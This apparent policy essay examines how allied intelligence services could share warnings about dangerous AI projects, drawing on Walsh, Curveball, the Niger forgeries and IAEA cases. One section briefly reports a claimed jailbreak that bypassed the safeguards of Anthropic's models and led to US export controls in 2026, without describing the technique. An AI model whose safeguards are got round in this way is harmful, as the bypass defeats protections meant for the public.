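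Beijing has an obvious interest in weakening export controls, but parts of its objection would be valid no matter who raised it. Countries have not agreed on what counts as a project of concern, so a closed group would be judging other countries' projects by standards those countries had no part in setting. Pax Silica mixes security and commerce, which makes it harder to show that those judgements are fair. Excluding China would also reduce the intelligence the group receives, because Chinese officials would have little reason to warn a coalition formed against them about a dangerous private project in China.

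The objection is weaker as an argument against all private sharing among allies. No government would tell a rival which of the rival's laboratories it was watching, and China presumably keeps its own collection secret too. Whether allies could safely give China some of their intelligence is a separate question. They could answer part of the objection without giving China any, by publishing their criteria for a project of concern and applying them to their own developers. That would be uncomfortable for the United States, because its companies run many of the projects most likely to meet any fair definition.

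## What would allies withhold from one another?

Governments that joined a coalition would still decide, report by report, what to share. They would probably withhold anything that would expose a sensitive source or might lead the recipient to do something they opposed. AI adds a commercial reason to withhold intelligence, because many of the leading developers are companies in allied countries, and intelligence about a foreign project could help those companies compete.

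### How each side can cheat

In *Defection and Hierarchy in International Intelligence Sharing*, the political scientist James Igoe Walsh treats sharing as an exchange in which either side may cheat, or "defect". The sender can invent or alter a report to influence what the other government does. It can also withhold a true report that might lead to a policy it dislikes, or claim that its sources are better than they are. The recipient can deliberately pass a report to a third country, or lose control of it unintentionally because one of its officials secretly works for someone else.

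Allies that withhold or slant intelligence are hard to catch. Governments seek intelligence on matters they are uncertain about, so they often have little to check a partner's report against. Ministers mostly read analysis, which a sender can slant more easily than a recording. A government cheated in a trade deal can complain in public and damage the cheat's reputation, but to do the same, a cheated intelligence service would have to reveal what it had received or expected to receive.

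Partners who specialise have more to lose if one of them stops contributing. Walsh imagines two states watching the same country, one with satellites and the other with agents inside the government. They learn more together than if each tried to cover everything, but if the first state points its satellites elsewhere, the second may lose sight of the country's missile production. Allies watching AI projects would run the same risk if one of them tracked chips and another recruited engineers as sources.

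Walsh describes five ways to limit cheating, including sharing only on topics where partners' interests agree and specifying exactly what each will provide. This is how the United States and China exchanged signals intelligence on the Soviet Union during the cold war. The Congressional Research Service's *United States Foreign Intelligence Relationships* confirms that Washington has dealt with adversaries over specific shared concerns.

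The other three ways involve hierarchy, in which a dominant state gains some authority over its partners. It can demand their raw material or supervise their collection, punish cheating by cutting off money or intelligence, and retrain or reorganise their services. Weaker states accept this because they get intelligence, aid or protection in return. The dominant state has to convince them that it won't exploit its position, for instance by relying on them for part of its coverage, which they could then withdraw.

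Walsh tests the idea on American relations with West Germany and Britain in the early cold war. Washington had more reason to distrust the West Germans and negotiated tighter control over their intelligence service. Britain is the harder test, because historians usually describe that partnership as close to equal. Walsh finds considerable American control there too, although the UKUSA Agreement gives both founders nearly the same rights.

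The United States could lead a similar hierarchy for AI, since other countries want its chips and models. But hierarchy mainly restrains the junior partners. None of them would have the authority to inspect the United States, which is home to many of the projects that might worry them.

### Intelligence as barter

*Foreign Intelligence Liaison* (Sims, 2006) describes liaison, or cooperation between intelligence services, as a form of barter. In the simplest deals, services trade intelligence for intelligence. In more complex ones, one side offers something else, such as military or political support. Sims thinks these deals are hard to manage and advises the United States to depend less on partners by investing in the collection it does best, including satellites.

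According to Walsh, Britain kept sharing intelligence with the Americans after the Second World War partly in the hope of getting their help with atomic weapons. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 blocked that help, but the two countries continued to exchange intercepts.

When services barter intelligence, even an honest partner has a reason to withhold some. A service that hands over everything at once has nothing left to trade, so a country with one valuable set of records may release them slowly. The UKUSA promise of continuous exchange guards against this, but a looser coalition would have no such promise. In the paper mill case, each of the three states could hold back its fragment until it was offered more in return.

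### Ordinary reasons for silence

The most familiar reason for withholding intelligence is to protect sources and methods, and American practice is strict. The NOFORN marking bars all foreign readers, so an allied officer working inside an American agency may be unable to read a report that the analyst at the next desk is writing. *Beyond NOFORN* (Corbett and Danoy, 2022) urges the American agencies to drop the marking entirely for Five Eyes staff who work inside them.

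Intelligence about AI could be especially likely to reveal its source. If a service reported the test scores of an unreleased foreign model, readers would know that the service had either reached someone on the test team or obtained a copy of the model. The service might prefer to say only that the model was "highly capable", but allies could do little with that.

Some limits are legal. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court ruled that a home secretary had acted unlawfully by agreeing to send American prosecutors evidence about two alleged members of an Islamic State cell without a promise that the two would not be executed. The ruling was based on data protection law for criminal cases, and intelligence services follow different rules. But a report on the nine engineers at the mill would also contain personal data, and a government might have to consider what the recipient would do to the engineers.

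The United States and its partners each fear that the other will leak. In *The International Politics of Intelligence Sharing*, a review of Walsh's 2009 book in the CIA's journal, Webb admitted to having thought of the problem as one of unreliable partners. After WikiLeaks published masses of American military and diplomatic documents, Webb asked whether partners might now find Washington untrustworthy. In 2023 Jack Teixeira, an American airman, posted secret documents in an online chat group. Some described private discussions among South Korean officials, so Seoul learned of the leak and the American spying at the same time.

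Governments also disagree about how to respond to intelligence. According to CSIS, some partners fear that the United States will use intelligence to manipulate their decisions, and some would be harmed politically at home if the relationship became public. A country may withhold a warning about a data centre if it expects the warning to lead to an air strike, even if it shares the concern about the data centre.

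### When the warning is also a recipe

Suppose a British intercept reveals how a Chinese laboratory trained a dangerous model with a tenth of the usual compute. Allies would need to know the method to work out who else could copy it and what signs to look for. But any AI company would also want it, since it could save a great deal of money. Britain could fairly easily remove the source from the report, but without the method the report would be of little use to allies.

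Allies had less commercial reason to withhold intelligence about chemical and nuclear weapons than they do about AI. A pesticide company gains almost nothing from learning how another country makes nerve gas, and a report on a hidden nuclear plant rarely helps a power company sell electricity. With AI, the same technique may improve both a customer-service program and a tool for attacking power grids.

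The UKUSA limit on commercial use would be harder to enforce for AI, because agencies depend on company staff to understand what they have found. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) cites reports that Anthropic engineers help the NSA use the company's Mythos model in cyber operations against adversaries. An engineer who helped an agency interpret a foreign training method would still remember it after returning to work at the company.

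Allies might suspect one another of industrial spying even when everyone was honest. France could hesitate to send Washington a method that would help OpenAI overtake Mistral. The United States has even more companies to protect, and might warn its allies of a threat but keep the method for its own agencies. A coalition could reduce these suspicions by letting only government testers see such methods and barring those testers from company jobs for a period, but it would then compete for staff with some of the world's best-paying employers.

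### New Zealand after 1985

In February 1985 New Zealand refused a visit by the USS *Buchanan* because the United States would not say whether the destroyer carried nuclear weapons. Washington cut back military cooperation and intelligence sharing, and the next year it suspended its commitment to defend New Zealand. The third-party rule barred Australia and Britain from making up the loss by forwarding American reports.

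The public knew about the cut but not its extent. In his 1996 book *Secret Power*, based largely on interviews with unnamed intelligence staff, the journalist Nicky Hager wrote that signals intelligence cooperation had continued and even grown. New Zealand opened a satellite interception station at Waihopai in 1989. David Lange, who had been prime minister during the dispute, complained in the book's foreword about how little officials had told him.

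If Hager was right, the United States punished New Zealand's politicians while continuing to use its listening posts. Sims's idea of barter would explain this, because New Zealand still had something the Americans wanted. A leaked American cable dated the full restoration of intelligence ties to August 2009, more than 24 years after the refusal, and New Zealand has kept its nuclear ban.

### Ukraine and the restrictions of 2025

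The American pause for Ukraine was much shorter and had more immediate effects. On 5 March 2025, CIA director John Ratcliffe confirmed that the United States had stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine. Presidents Trump and Zelensky had quarrelled in front of television cameras five days earlier. Maxar, a satellite company, also confirmed that the US government had suspended Ukraine's access to a government service that supplied Maxar's commercial images.

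The pause ended on 11 March, when Ukraine accepted an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire and the two governments announced that sharing would resume. The scope of the pause is less certain. Some unnamed officials described a nearly complete halt, while others said it mainly affected intelligence for strikes inside Russia. In November 2025 Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that Washington had threatened to cut sharing again to make Ukraine accept a peace plan.

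Ukraine and New Zealand lost access to American intelligence after resisting American policy on other matters, not for leaking or inventing intelligence. Walsh expects a dominant state to punish cheating, but in both cases the United States used intelligence as leverage in a wider dispute. An ally in an AI coalition could therefore handle intelligence properly and still stop receiving warnings because of a dispute over tariffs or troops.

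Three more restrictions were reported later in 2025, and the evidence for them varies. CBS News reported in August that Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, had signed a memo in July barring American agencies from sharing intelligence about the Russia–Ukraine peace talks with foreign partners, including the other Five Eyes countries. The report relied on unnamed American officials and did not suggest that sharing on other subjects had stopped.

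The Dutch restriction is the best documented, because the heads of both intelligence services described it themselves. In October Erik Akerboom, who led the civilian service, and Peter Reesink, who led the military one, told the newspaper *de Volkskrant* that they had become more careful about what they sent to the United States. They decided what to share case by case, and Akerboom mentioned the politicisation of intelligence and possible human rights violations. Both men said that working relations remained good. They gave no examples of withheld reports, so outsiders can't tell how much the Americans lost.

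In November CNN reported that Britain had stopped sharing some intelligence with the United States about suspected drug boats in the Caribbean. Unnamed sources said British officials considered American strikes on the boats illegal and did not want to be complicit in them. Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, called the story false, and the British government declined to discuss intelligence matters.

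If CNN's sources were right, the British case is the closest parallel to AI counterproliferation. British tips had helped the US Coast Guard stop boats, arrest the crews and seize the drugs. The Americans then began using the same kind of information to kill people. An ally that reported a shipment of chips would likewise want to know whether the country receiving the report planned to inspect the crate or bomb the data centre it was going to. Originator control lets the ally set conditions on how the report is used before sending it, but the ally would have trouble enforcing them afterwards.

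### The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models

The United States began withholding the strongest AI models from allies on 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that day that the department's letter required a licence to send the models abroad or transfer them to foreign persons inside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explained that the order also covered the company's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off all users, including Americans.

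The reason for the order is disputed. An administration official told Axios that another company had claimed to have jailbroken Mythos, bypassing its safeguards. The official added that the models had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its national security systems. Anthropic understood the complaint to be about Fable. It said the technique had found only a few minor software flaws, all previously known, and that other public models could find them too.

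Allies received no special treatment. Digital Watch's *Anthropic AI restrictions reignite debate over AI sovereignty* cites reports that the other Five Eyes countries and the UK AI Security Institute lost access. Anthropic says the institute had helped test safeguards in the weeks before Fable's launch. According to Chatham House, the European Union secured an offer of access to Mythos after weeks of negotiation, then lost it within days.

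Britain asked the White House for an exemption. The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* repeats a claim from an unnamed source close to Trump, quoted in the *Telegraph*, that there was "zero chance" of one. The source may have exaggerated, but when the US government first relaxed the restrictions, on 26 June, it let Anthropic restore Mythos only to a small group of American cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Fortune (2026) reported that the letter allowing this did not change the restrictions on Fable.

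Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) confirms that the government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable became available worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained an extra filter that, according to The Free Press Journal, blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time. Fortune (2026) reported on 1 July that the company had also promised to let federal authorities test its future frontier models before release. Allies did not automatically get access to Mythos when the order ended, and Anthropic was still working with the government to extend it to international partners.

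The June order matters for intelligence sharing because allies may need the best models to analyse what they collect, even though it didn't stop the Five Eyes from exchanging intercepts. If several services relied on the same American model, a single order could weaken all of them at once. At the G7 summit that month, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, compared the shutdown to the 2008 financial crisis and warned about depending on a single provider.

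A second dispute followed in September, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the UK AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Politico first reported the request, and a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute. A senior American official said the aim was to secure US systems before sharing the models with partners, much the same reason as in June.

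The same official said this had been the policy for every new frontier model. That is hard to reconcile with the institute's work on Fable before its launch, unless the Americans had tested it first. In October the *Telegraph* reported that the administration had withdrawn the request. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) carried the news, but the president's representatives and both companies had not responded to requests for comment. The evidence for the reversal was therefore weaker than for the original request.

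### Would friends report on each other?

Suppose the holding company behind the paper mill belonged to an AI developer in a fourth country, and all four countries were allies. The banking state could ask the developer's government about the project, but that government might already have approved it and want everyone to drop the matter. Telling the hydropower state first would be more useful but would offend the fourth ally. Many services would probably wait for more evidence, and by then the training run there might be finished.

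Allies sometimes inform on their friends. In 2021 the Danish broadcaster DR reported, citing unnamed sources, that Denmark's military intelligence service had helped the NSA spy on politicians in Germany, France, Norway and Sweden, all countries friendly to both Denmark and the United States. Intelligence about AI is likely to flow the same way, from smaller allies to larger ones. A third government might tell the United States about a worrying French project, but few would risk their access to American intelligence, chips and models by warning France about an American one.

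The United States is also unlikely to tell allies everything it knows about its own AI developers. Reporting a dangerous failure could frighten a company's customers and investors, and might reveal weaknesses that a foreign intelligence service could use. On 9 October 2026, Trump's AI task force said that developers must report security incidents with their models. This should give the government more to share with allies, though it could still decide to share nothing.

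A company might warn an ally directly. Anthropic and OpenAI have already promised to share warnings by signing the Paris Declaration. They would have a strong motive to warn a country whose banks or hospitals used a faulty model, since the country would soon find out anyway. Warning an ally about an unreleased model would be more awkward, especially if the US government had asked them to keep the model in the United States.

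The UK AI Security Institute's tests are probably the best existing way for one ally to check another's developers. They let British officials examine American models without intercepting communications or waiting for someone to admit a problem. But the developers take part voluntarily, and in September a request from the White House put the arrangement in doubt. A coalition could make this access a mutual commitment, with each member's testers allowed to examine the others' most capable models before release. The United States would give up the most, because its partners have far fewer such models to offer in return.

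## How far can a warning drawn from several services be trusted?

Agreement among several services makes a warning more trustworthy only if they learned of the project separately. Allies usually remove the source from the intelligence they share, so a minister who hears that three governments suspect the same site may be hearing claims that all came from one informant. Official inquiries in the United States and Britain examined how their intelligence services came to rely on informants they had not properly checked before the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

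### One source that looks like two

In circular reporting, one source's claim reaches several services, which then seem to confirm one another. For example, an informant may talk to a single service, which passes the claim to two partners. Each partner includes it in an assessment and sends that to the others. This can happen without anyone lying, and it leaves one person's claim in the files of three countries.

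Suppose, for illustration, that 20 of the 1,000 sites on a watch list (2 per cent) host a covert AI project. A source reports a project at half of those 20 sites and at a tenth of the other 980, so it is five times more likely to report a project at a site that has one than at a site that doesn't. It names 10 sites with a project and 98 without, so a site it names has about a 9 per cent chance of hosting one.

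A second source, equally accurate and unconnected to the first, would also name half of those 10 sites and a tenth of the other 98. A site that both name would then have about a 34 per cent chance of being one of the 10. But if the second report comes from the first source by another route, it names the same 108 sites and rules out none.

| Evidence | Sites with a project | Sites without one | Chance of a project |
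|---|---|---|---|
| No report | 20 | 980 | 2% |
| One report | 10 | 98 | 9% |
| Two independent reports | 5 | 9.8 | 34% |
| Two reports from one hidden source | 10 | 98 | 9% |

By Bayes' theorem, each independent report multiplies the odds by five, from 1:49 to 5:49 and then 25:49. An analyst who mistook five copies of one report for five independent reports would put the chance above 98 per cent.

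Analysts often don't know whether two reports share a source, and even a modest suspicion that they do should lower their estimate. If there was a one-in-ten chance from the start that the two services were using the same source, the 34 per cent falls to about 23, and with an even chance it falls to about 12. The drop is steep because one mistake by a shared source is enough to produce two matching false reports, while two unconnected sources seldom make the same mistake about the same site.

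Originator control makes the error hard to detect. In the paper mill case, suppose the banking state sends a tear-line report about the nine engineers to both the trading state and the hydropower state. With permission, the hydropower state uses the information in its own assessment without naming the source, and sends that assessment to the trading state. The trading state now has two reports about the engineers. To find out whether they share a source, it would have to tell the hydropower state what the banking state had sent, which it is not allowed to do without the banking state's consent. The tear-line report also left out the names and dates that might reveal the match. Only the banking state could easily spot the duplication, and it may never see the trading state's final assessment.

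### Curveball

Curveball was the American code name for an Iraqi who arrived in Munich in November 1999 and asked for asylum. *The Record on Curveball* (Prados, 2007), following CBS News, identifies him as Rafid Ahmed Alwan. He told the BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service, that Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile plants. The BND shared his claims with the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which passed them to the CIA and other agencies.

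The most detailed official account is the WMD Commission's *Case Study* of Iraq. The commission, appointed by President Bush and chaired by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb, reported in March 2005. It found that the DIA had circulated almost 100 reports from Curveball between January 2000 and September 2001 without trying to check whether he was truthful. The DIA's human intelligence branch considered itself only a "conduit" and left the checking to analysts.

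The Germans would not let the Americans question Curveball, saying that he would refuse to speak to them. They had also said that he spoke no English. The one American official who met him before the war, in May 2000, found that he spoke excellent English and seemed to have a hangover. According to Prados, interviews held in English and Arabic were translated into German and then into English before the CIA read them.

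Some evidence against Curveball was available early. In 2001 two foreign services noted that satellite images showed a wall across the path that his mobile trailers supposedly used. American analysts speculated that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to deceive them. In April 2002 another service that received his reports told the CIA that it believed much of what he said, but that some of his behaviour was typical of a fabricator. The service still officially supported his reporting.

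In October 2002 the American agencies' joint assessment, the National Intelligence Estimate, stated with "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons. It attributed the claim about mobile plants to multiple sources, who were Curveball and three others, each of whom had supplied a single report. The DIA had declared one of the three a fabricator in May 2002 but had not recalled the report, so analysts began using it again two months later. Another took back his story after the war.

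Foreign services also seemed to confirm Curveball's account. A CIA memo from December 2002 noted that several of them judged him credible, and that all the services at a 2001 meeting had called his core reporting reliable. Their agreement added little unless they had sources of their own. One service had recently repeated its support but declined to give details of any source that might back him up.

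The dispute over the final warnings remains unsettled. Tyler Drumheller, who ran the CIA's European division, said a German official had warned him in autumn 2002 that Curveball might be a fabricator. George Tenet, the CIA director, later wrote that the German denied this and remembered saying only that Curveball was a single source whose information could not be verified. Either version was reason for caution. In December the BND again refused access but agreed to let the Americans use the claims publicly. Colin Powell, the secretary of state, was unaware of the doubts when he presented the claims to the United Nations Security Council on 5 February 2003. According to the Los Angeles Times' *How U.S. Fell Under the Spell of ‘Curveball’*, Bush cited the mobile plants in at least four speeches and statements before the war, and other world leaders repeated the charge.

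After the invasion, investigators learned that Curveball had lost his job in 1995, the year he said the secret work began there. He had also been abroad in 1998, when he claimed to have seen an accident kill 12 workers. The CIA finally questioned him in March 2004. He could not explain the wall, and the agency recalled his reports that May.

Curveball's claims also affected judgements on other subjects. One analyst told the WMD Commission that chemical weapons specialists had been coming to believe that Iraq had not much of a chemical weapons programme. Curveball's reports changed their minds, because they reasoned that a country hiding biological weapons was probably hiding chemical ones too.

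### Three reports and one forgery

Reports that Niger had agreed to sell uranium to Iraq are a simpler example of repetition that looked like confirmation. In April 2003 the CIA recalled three reports from a foreign service after concluding that they all relied on forged documents. The IAEA had recognised the forgeries immediately. One document mentioned a meeting on Wednesday, 7 July 2000, but that date was a Friday. The CIA could have examined copies in October 2002 but did so only months later.

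Britain maintained that it had other evidence. The British inquiry, led by Lord Butler, a former head of the civil service, found the government's statement that Iraq had sought African uranium well-founded, because the government had intelligence from several sources and had not seen the forgeries when it made its assessment. But in June 2003 the CIA decided there was no longer enough other reporting to conclude that Iraq had pursued uranium abroad. Outsiders can't tell which ally was right without knowing whether Britain's sources were truly separate.

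### What the inquiries found

The WMD Commission warned that services which exchange reports without revealing their sources may unknowingly confirm one another. It thought Western services seemed unanimous about Iraq partly because they shared so many reports, and even analysis. But it mainly blamed the analysts' assumptions for the mistake about biological weapons. Analysts had underestimated Iraq's programmes before the 1991 Gulf War and were determined not to be fooled again. When searches found nothing, they took this as a sign that Iraq was good at hiding things. Knowing how many sources they had would have made them more cautious, but might not have changed their minds.

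Butler's review, published in July 2004, also found weaknesses in how Britain checked its sources. According to a ministerial summary of the review in Hansard (2004), Parliament's official record, checks after the war had thrown doubt on a high proportion of the human sources and their reports, including the reporting behind the claim that Iraq could use some chemical and biological weapons within 45 minutes. Reports from a foreign service about Iraqi production of biological agents were "seriously flawed".

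BASIC (2018), a security think tank, quotes the review as saying that over-reliance on dissidents and émigrés was not a major cause of the weaknesses in Britain's human intelligence. A press summary published by the Acronym Institute listed over-reliance on dissident Iraqis among the failings, but the quotation is better evidence.

The review also described a report that Brian Jones, a defence intelligence specialist, and his staff were not allowed to see. Officials withheld it to protect the source, but Jones and his staff were among the few people in British intelligence who could judge its technical reliability.

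### Remedies and their costs

Giving each source a code number would be the most direct protection against double counting. The service that runs the source would assign the number, and every partner that used the information would have to include the number in its own assessments. Readers who saw the same number twice would know that the information came from one source, without learning who it was. At the time of the Iraq assessments, most CIA reports gave analysts no way to tell whether two reports came from the same source. The agency introduced fuller descriptions of its sources in September 2004.

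Someone who collected every report with the same source number could work out who had known all those things. Changing the number for each subject would reduce that risk, but might hide the fact that one source had influenced several judgements, as Curveball did. Numbers would also fail to reveal the shared source if an informant sold the same story to two services and each assigned its own number. To catch that, a few trusted officers would have to compare identities, which takes time and puts the source at more risk.

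Partners also need a way to check a source they cannot meet. The WMD Commission recommended that the CIA set common standards for validating human sources, including those that foreign services supply. It thought American leaders should have pressed harder for access to Curveball, even if that damaged relations with the Germans. PBS's *White House Orders Intelligence Changes Based on WMD Report* (2005) reported that the administration had accepted 70 of the commission's 74 recommendations. An AI coalition could agree that when a serious warning depends on one person, partners may question that person or at least read the transcripts. If the originator refused, the warning would have to include that fact.

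Confidence levels take little time to state, but their meaning has to be clear. The Iraq estimate called Curveball "credible", apparently meaning only that his story was technically plausible, but an ordinary reader would have thought he was reliable. Drafters also dropped phrases such as "we assess" from the summary when they matched it to a public version. A tear-line could lose its caveats in the same way. Allies would do better to give a range of probabilities and the main reason for it. However, high confidence about events inside a laboratory may suggest that someone there is an informant.

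Recorded dissent helps if readers can see the reasons for it. Iraq was trying to buy aluminium tubes, which most American agencies thought were for centrifuges to enrich uranium. Without the tubes, the CIA would not have concluded that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The Department of Energy, which had more expertise, correctly thought the tubes were not for centrifuges, but reached the same conclusion from other evidence. The phrase "most agencies believe" hid this contradiction. Writing out each position takes time, and a leak could show a suspect which ally was least convinced.

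Separate national assessments would take the most time and staff. Each government would write its own judgement before reading anyone else's. The governments would still have to pool the underlying facts, or nobody would connect the freight agent to the mill. Even then, analysts who began with the same assumptions could make the same mistake separately. The WMD Commission therefore wanted some teams officially assigned to argue against the prevailing view.

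When a source turns out to be false, partners need to withdraw everything that relied on it. Originator control can help, because a service that has approved each further use of its intelligence should know whom to notify. A prompt recall takes little time, but it reveals to partners that the service was deceived.

### Contested evidence about AI

Two services' assessments of an AI project could share an error even if their sources were separate. Few people can judge whether a particular group could train a dangerous model, so both services might consult the same former engineer. They might also rely on the same published estimate or analyse their evidence with the same AI model. A warning should therefore list the experts and tools behind it as well as the number of sources.

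A vote among countries would also be a poor way to settle a technical dispute. A government with experienced model testers should usually have more influence than one without them, but it should have to show its calculations. In the Iraq case, the army's rocket specialists said the tubes were too precisely made for rockets, although they did not know the specifications of comparable Iraqi, Italian or American rockets.

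Allies may find it easier to count chips than to judge what a group can do with them. According to the WMD Commission's *List of Findings and Recommendations*, American intelligence accurately assessed what nuclear equipment Libya had obtained but was less successful in judging how well Libya could use it. Analysts might be 90 per cent sure that the chips had reached the mill. If they had, the analysts might put the chance that the tenant was training a large model at 60 per cent, and the chance that such a model would be dangerous at 30 per cent. The chance that all three are true is about 16 per cent. A summary that began with the 90 per cent would make the warning seem more certain than it is, so each step needs its own estimate.

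More surveillance can also be mistaken for more activity. The United States more than doubled its satellite coverage of suspected Iraqi weapons sites from 2001 to 2002, and analysts who did not know this thought activity at the sites had increased. If several allies began photographing the mill after the first warning, they would see more lorries even if deliveries had not changed. Each service should report how often it looked at the mill before and after that warning.

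Analysts should also decide in advance what evidence would clear the tenant. If they assume the cryptocurrency business is a cover and its records are forged, nothing the tenant produces can change their minds. Doubting a warning too much is also dangerous. Before the 1991 war, American analysts expected Iraq to need until the late 1990s to build a nuclear weapon, but they later learned that it had been much closer.

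These checks would be hard to finish before a short training run ended. An American National Intelligence Estimate normally takes several months, and even the rushed one on Iraq took about three weeks, far longer than the mill would need to pass the draft treaty's limit. Allies could send a first warning within hours, marking it if it came from only one source, and follow it with separate assessments. The first warning would need an expiry date so that partners did not keep repeating it after the evidence had changed.

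## Can secret intelligence be given to an international body that includes rivals?

Allies may have to persuade governments they would never trust with an intercept if they want to get inspectors into a foreign data centre or impose sanctions that other countries will respect. Those governments may not believe a warning that only the allies have checked. The allies could instead give their evidence to an international body whose staff would examine it in private and announce their conclusions. Governments have given the IAEA nuclear intelligence in this way since the early 1990s, even though Russia and China are members. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would create a similar body for AI, but allies would find it harder to trust that body with secrets because it would pass everything it received to the United States and China.

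### The disclosure dilemma

The political scientists Carnegie and Carson, in *Secrets in Global Governance*, describe a disclosure dilemma. A government that catches another breaking a rule can gain by exposing the violation, because other countries may then put pressure on the violator. But the violator may also work out how it was caught, and then move its equipment, change its phones or arrest the informant. A government doesn't face this dilemma if its source is already lost or if it doesn't want to embarrass the violator.

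In 1978 the United States had clear signs that Pakistan had misled it about a secret nuclear weapons programme. American officials recognised that publicity would help other countries act, but they kept quiet. The United States had made the opposite choice in 1962, when it published photographs of Soviet missiles in Cuba. The photographs won President Kennedy wide support, but a CIA memo complained the next year that the Soviets would "know exactly what mistakes to avoid in the future".

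A tear-line report is not much help here. Allies may accept a bare conclusion from a service they know, but other governments may suspect it of manipulating them. Carnegie and Carson imagine that the United States trusts only Britain and Australia with its raw intelligence but needs the votes of Ghana and Estonia on the IAEA's Board of Governors, where member states decide what to do about violations.

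One proposed solution is to give the intelligence only to a few vetted staff at the international body. The body's experts compare it with other evidence and may send inspectors. The body then publishes its conclusion, or whatever the inspectors found, and keeps the original report secret. For this to work, governments must believe that the staff can keep secrets and will judge the evidence on technical grounds.

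An international body's security does not have to be perfect. An official at one organisation told Carnegie and Carson that its members expected a few states known for cyber espionage to get into some of its systems, but that it still kept most others out. That would be less reassuring for AI, because some of the states best able to break in are also likely to run the projects under suspicion.

Governments may also stay silent to protect the rules themselves. Carnegie and Carson argue in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* that publicising violations can weaken rules by showing how common cheating is and making it seem more threatening. A vault would not remove that risk. If an international body announced that a country had a hidden AI project, the country's neighbours might start their own.

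### What happened when the IAEA improved its secrecy

Carnegie and Carson (2019), in *The Disclosure Dilemma*, tested the theory on the IAEA by collecting new data on the intelligence governments had given the agency and analysing all cases of nuclear proliferation. They found that after the agency strengthened its protection of intelligence, governments shared more of it and the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell.

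The increase in sharing is the more convincing result. Carnegie and Carson's wider project compares periods before and after such reforms, and they say that the end of the cold war made it politically possible for the IAEA to change. But the end of the cold war also gave some countries less reason to want nuclear weapons, and the discovery of Iraq's secret programme in 1991 led governments to strengthen inspections. Carnegie and Carson try to control for other influences, but the effect of better secrecy is hard to separate from everything else that changed in those years. The data can also include only disclosures that researchers could discover, and a fall in suspected facilities could partly be due to some countries getting better at hiding them.

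Even if an international body could keep secrets perfectly, governments would still choose which intelligence to give it. Carnegie and Carson expect them to inform on rivals and protect friends, which they call a subtle form of influence in *Nuclear Proliferation* (2020). An AI body that depended on intelligence from America's allies would probably learn much more about Chinese laboratories than about American ones.

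### Satellite images of North Korea, 1993

In May 1992 North Korea gave the IAEA its first declaration of nuclear material. It said it had only once separated plutonium, which can be used in bombs, and had obtained about 90 grams. Inspectors took samples at the Yongbyon nuclear complex, and laboratory tests suggested that North Korea had separated plutonium several times.

American satellite images showed two undeclared sites at Yongbyon that appeared to hold nuclear waste. Someone had tried to disguise one with soil and trees. Samples of the waste could have shown how much plutonium North Korea had made. In early February 1993, the IAEA's director, Hans Blix, therefore requested a special inspection, which covers places a country has not declared, but North Korea refused.

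On 22 February Blix's staff showed the American images to the Board in a closed session. Three days later the Board told North Korea to admit the inspectors within a month. North Korea responded on 12 March by announcing that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Policy and the IAEA* (2002) treats the episode as one of the agency's most serious challenges of the period. On 1 April the Board referred the case to the UN Security Council, with China voting against.

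North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June, a day before it would have taken effect. The next year it agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium production, but the deal postponed the inspection of the two sites, and that inspection never took place. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

The images helped persuade a board that included countries with which Washington would never have shared its intelligence files. The inspectors' own samples supported the same conclusion, so members did not have to rely on the Americans alone. The United States also revealed fairly little by showing the images, because a country that disguises a site with trees already expects satellites to be watching. The board's agreement on the evidence did not, however, get inspectors into the sites.

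### The Fordow disclosure, 2009

The United States, Britain and France kept their intelligence on Iran's Fordow plant to themselves for much longer. American officials later said the allies had watched for several years as Iran built it inside a mountain near the city of Qom.

On 21 September 2009 Iran told the IAEA in a letter that it was building a second uranium enrichment plant. American officials believed Iran had learned that the plant had been discovered. The allies briefed the agency within days, and on 25 September President Obama, President Sarkozy and Prime Minister Brown disclosed the plant at a summit in Pittsburgh. American officials said it would hold about 3,000 centrifuges, too few to supply a power station but enough to make material for a bomb.

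Inspectors visited in late October and found construction of the plant well advanced. On 27 November the Board urged Iran to stop building, and Russia and China both voted in favour. Iran refused and began enriching uranium at Fordow about two years later. The United States bombed the plant and other sites in June 2025.

The IAEA had improved its protection of intelligence long before 2009, but that year the allies told it about the Fordow plant only after Iran had. They may have wanted to be certain of the plant's purpose, or feared that a request for an inspection would prompt Iran to change its plans. This is consistent with the theory, because better protection reduces the risk of sharing but does not eliminate it.

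### Why suspects call the evidence biased or forged

Iran could not dismiss the evidence about Fordow as a forgery, because the plant existed. It argued that it had declared the plant voluntarily and that the rules did not yet require it to, but the IAEA disagreed.

Documents are easier to dispute. Other governments gave the IAEA papers about suspected weapons research in Iran. Iran called the papers forgeries, and some of those governments would not let the agency give it copies. Even an innocent country cannot easily rebut a document it has not seen. North Korea had likewise rejected the case against it in 1993 as an American fabrication.

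Suspected states have some grounds for distrust, since the evidence usually comes from their enemies and is sometimes false. In *The Age of Deception*, Mohamed ElBaradei, who led the IAEA before the Iraq War, recalls that the agency's exposure of the forged Niger documents "made little impact". In late 2012 the press published a leaked diagram that supposedly showed Iranian calculations for a nuclear explosion, and physicists soon pointed out an error in it. Hibbs (2012) argued in *Intel Inside* that the agency had to treat intelligence from other countries with care and had not explained to its members how its methods were changing.

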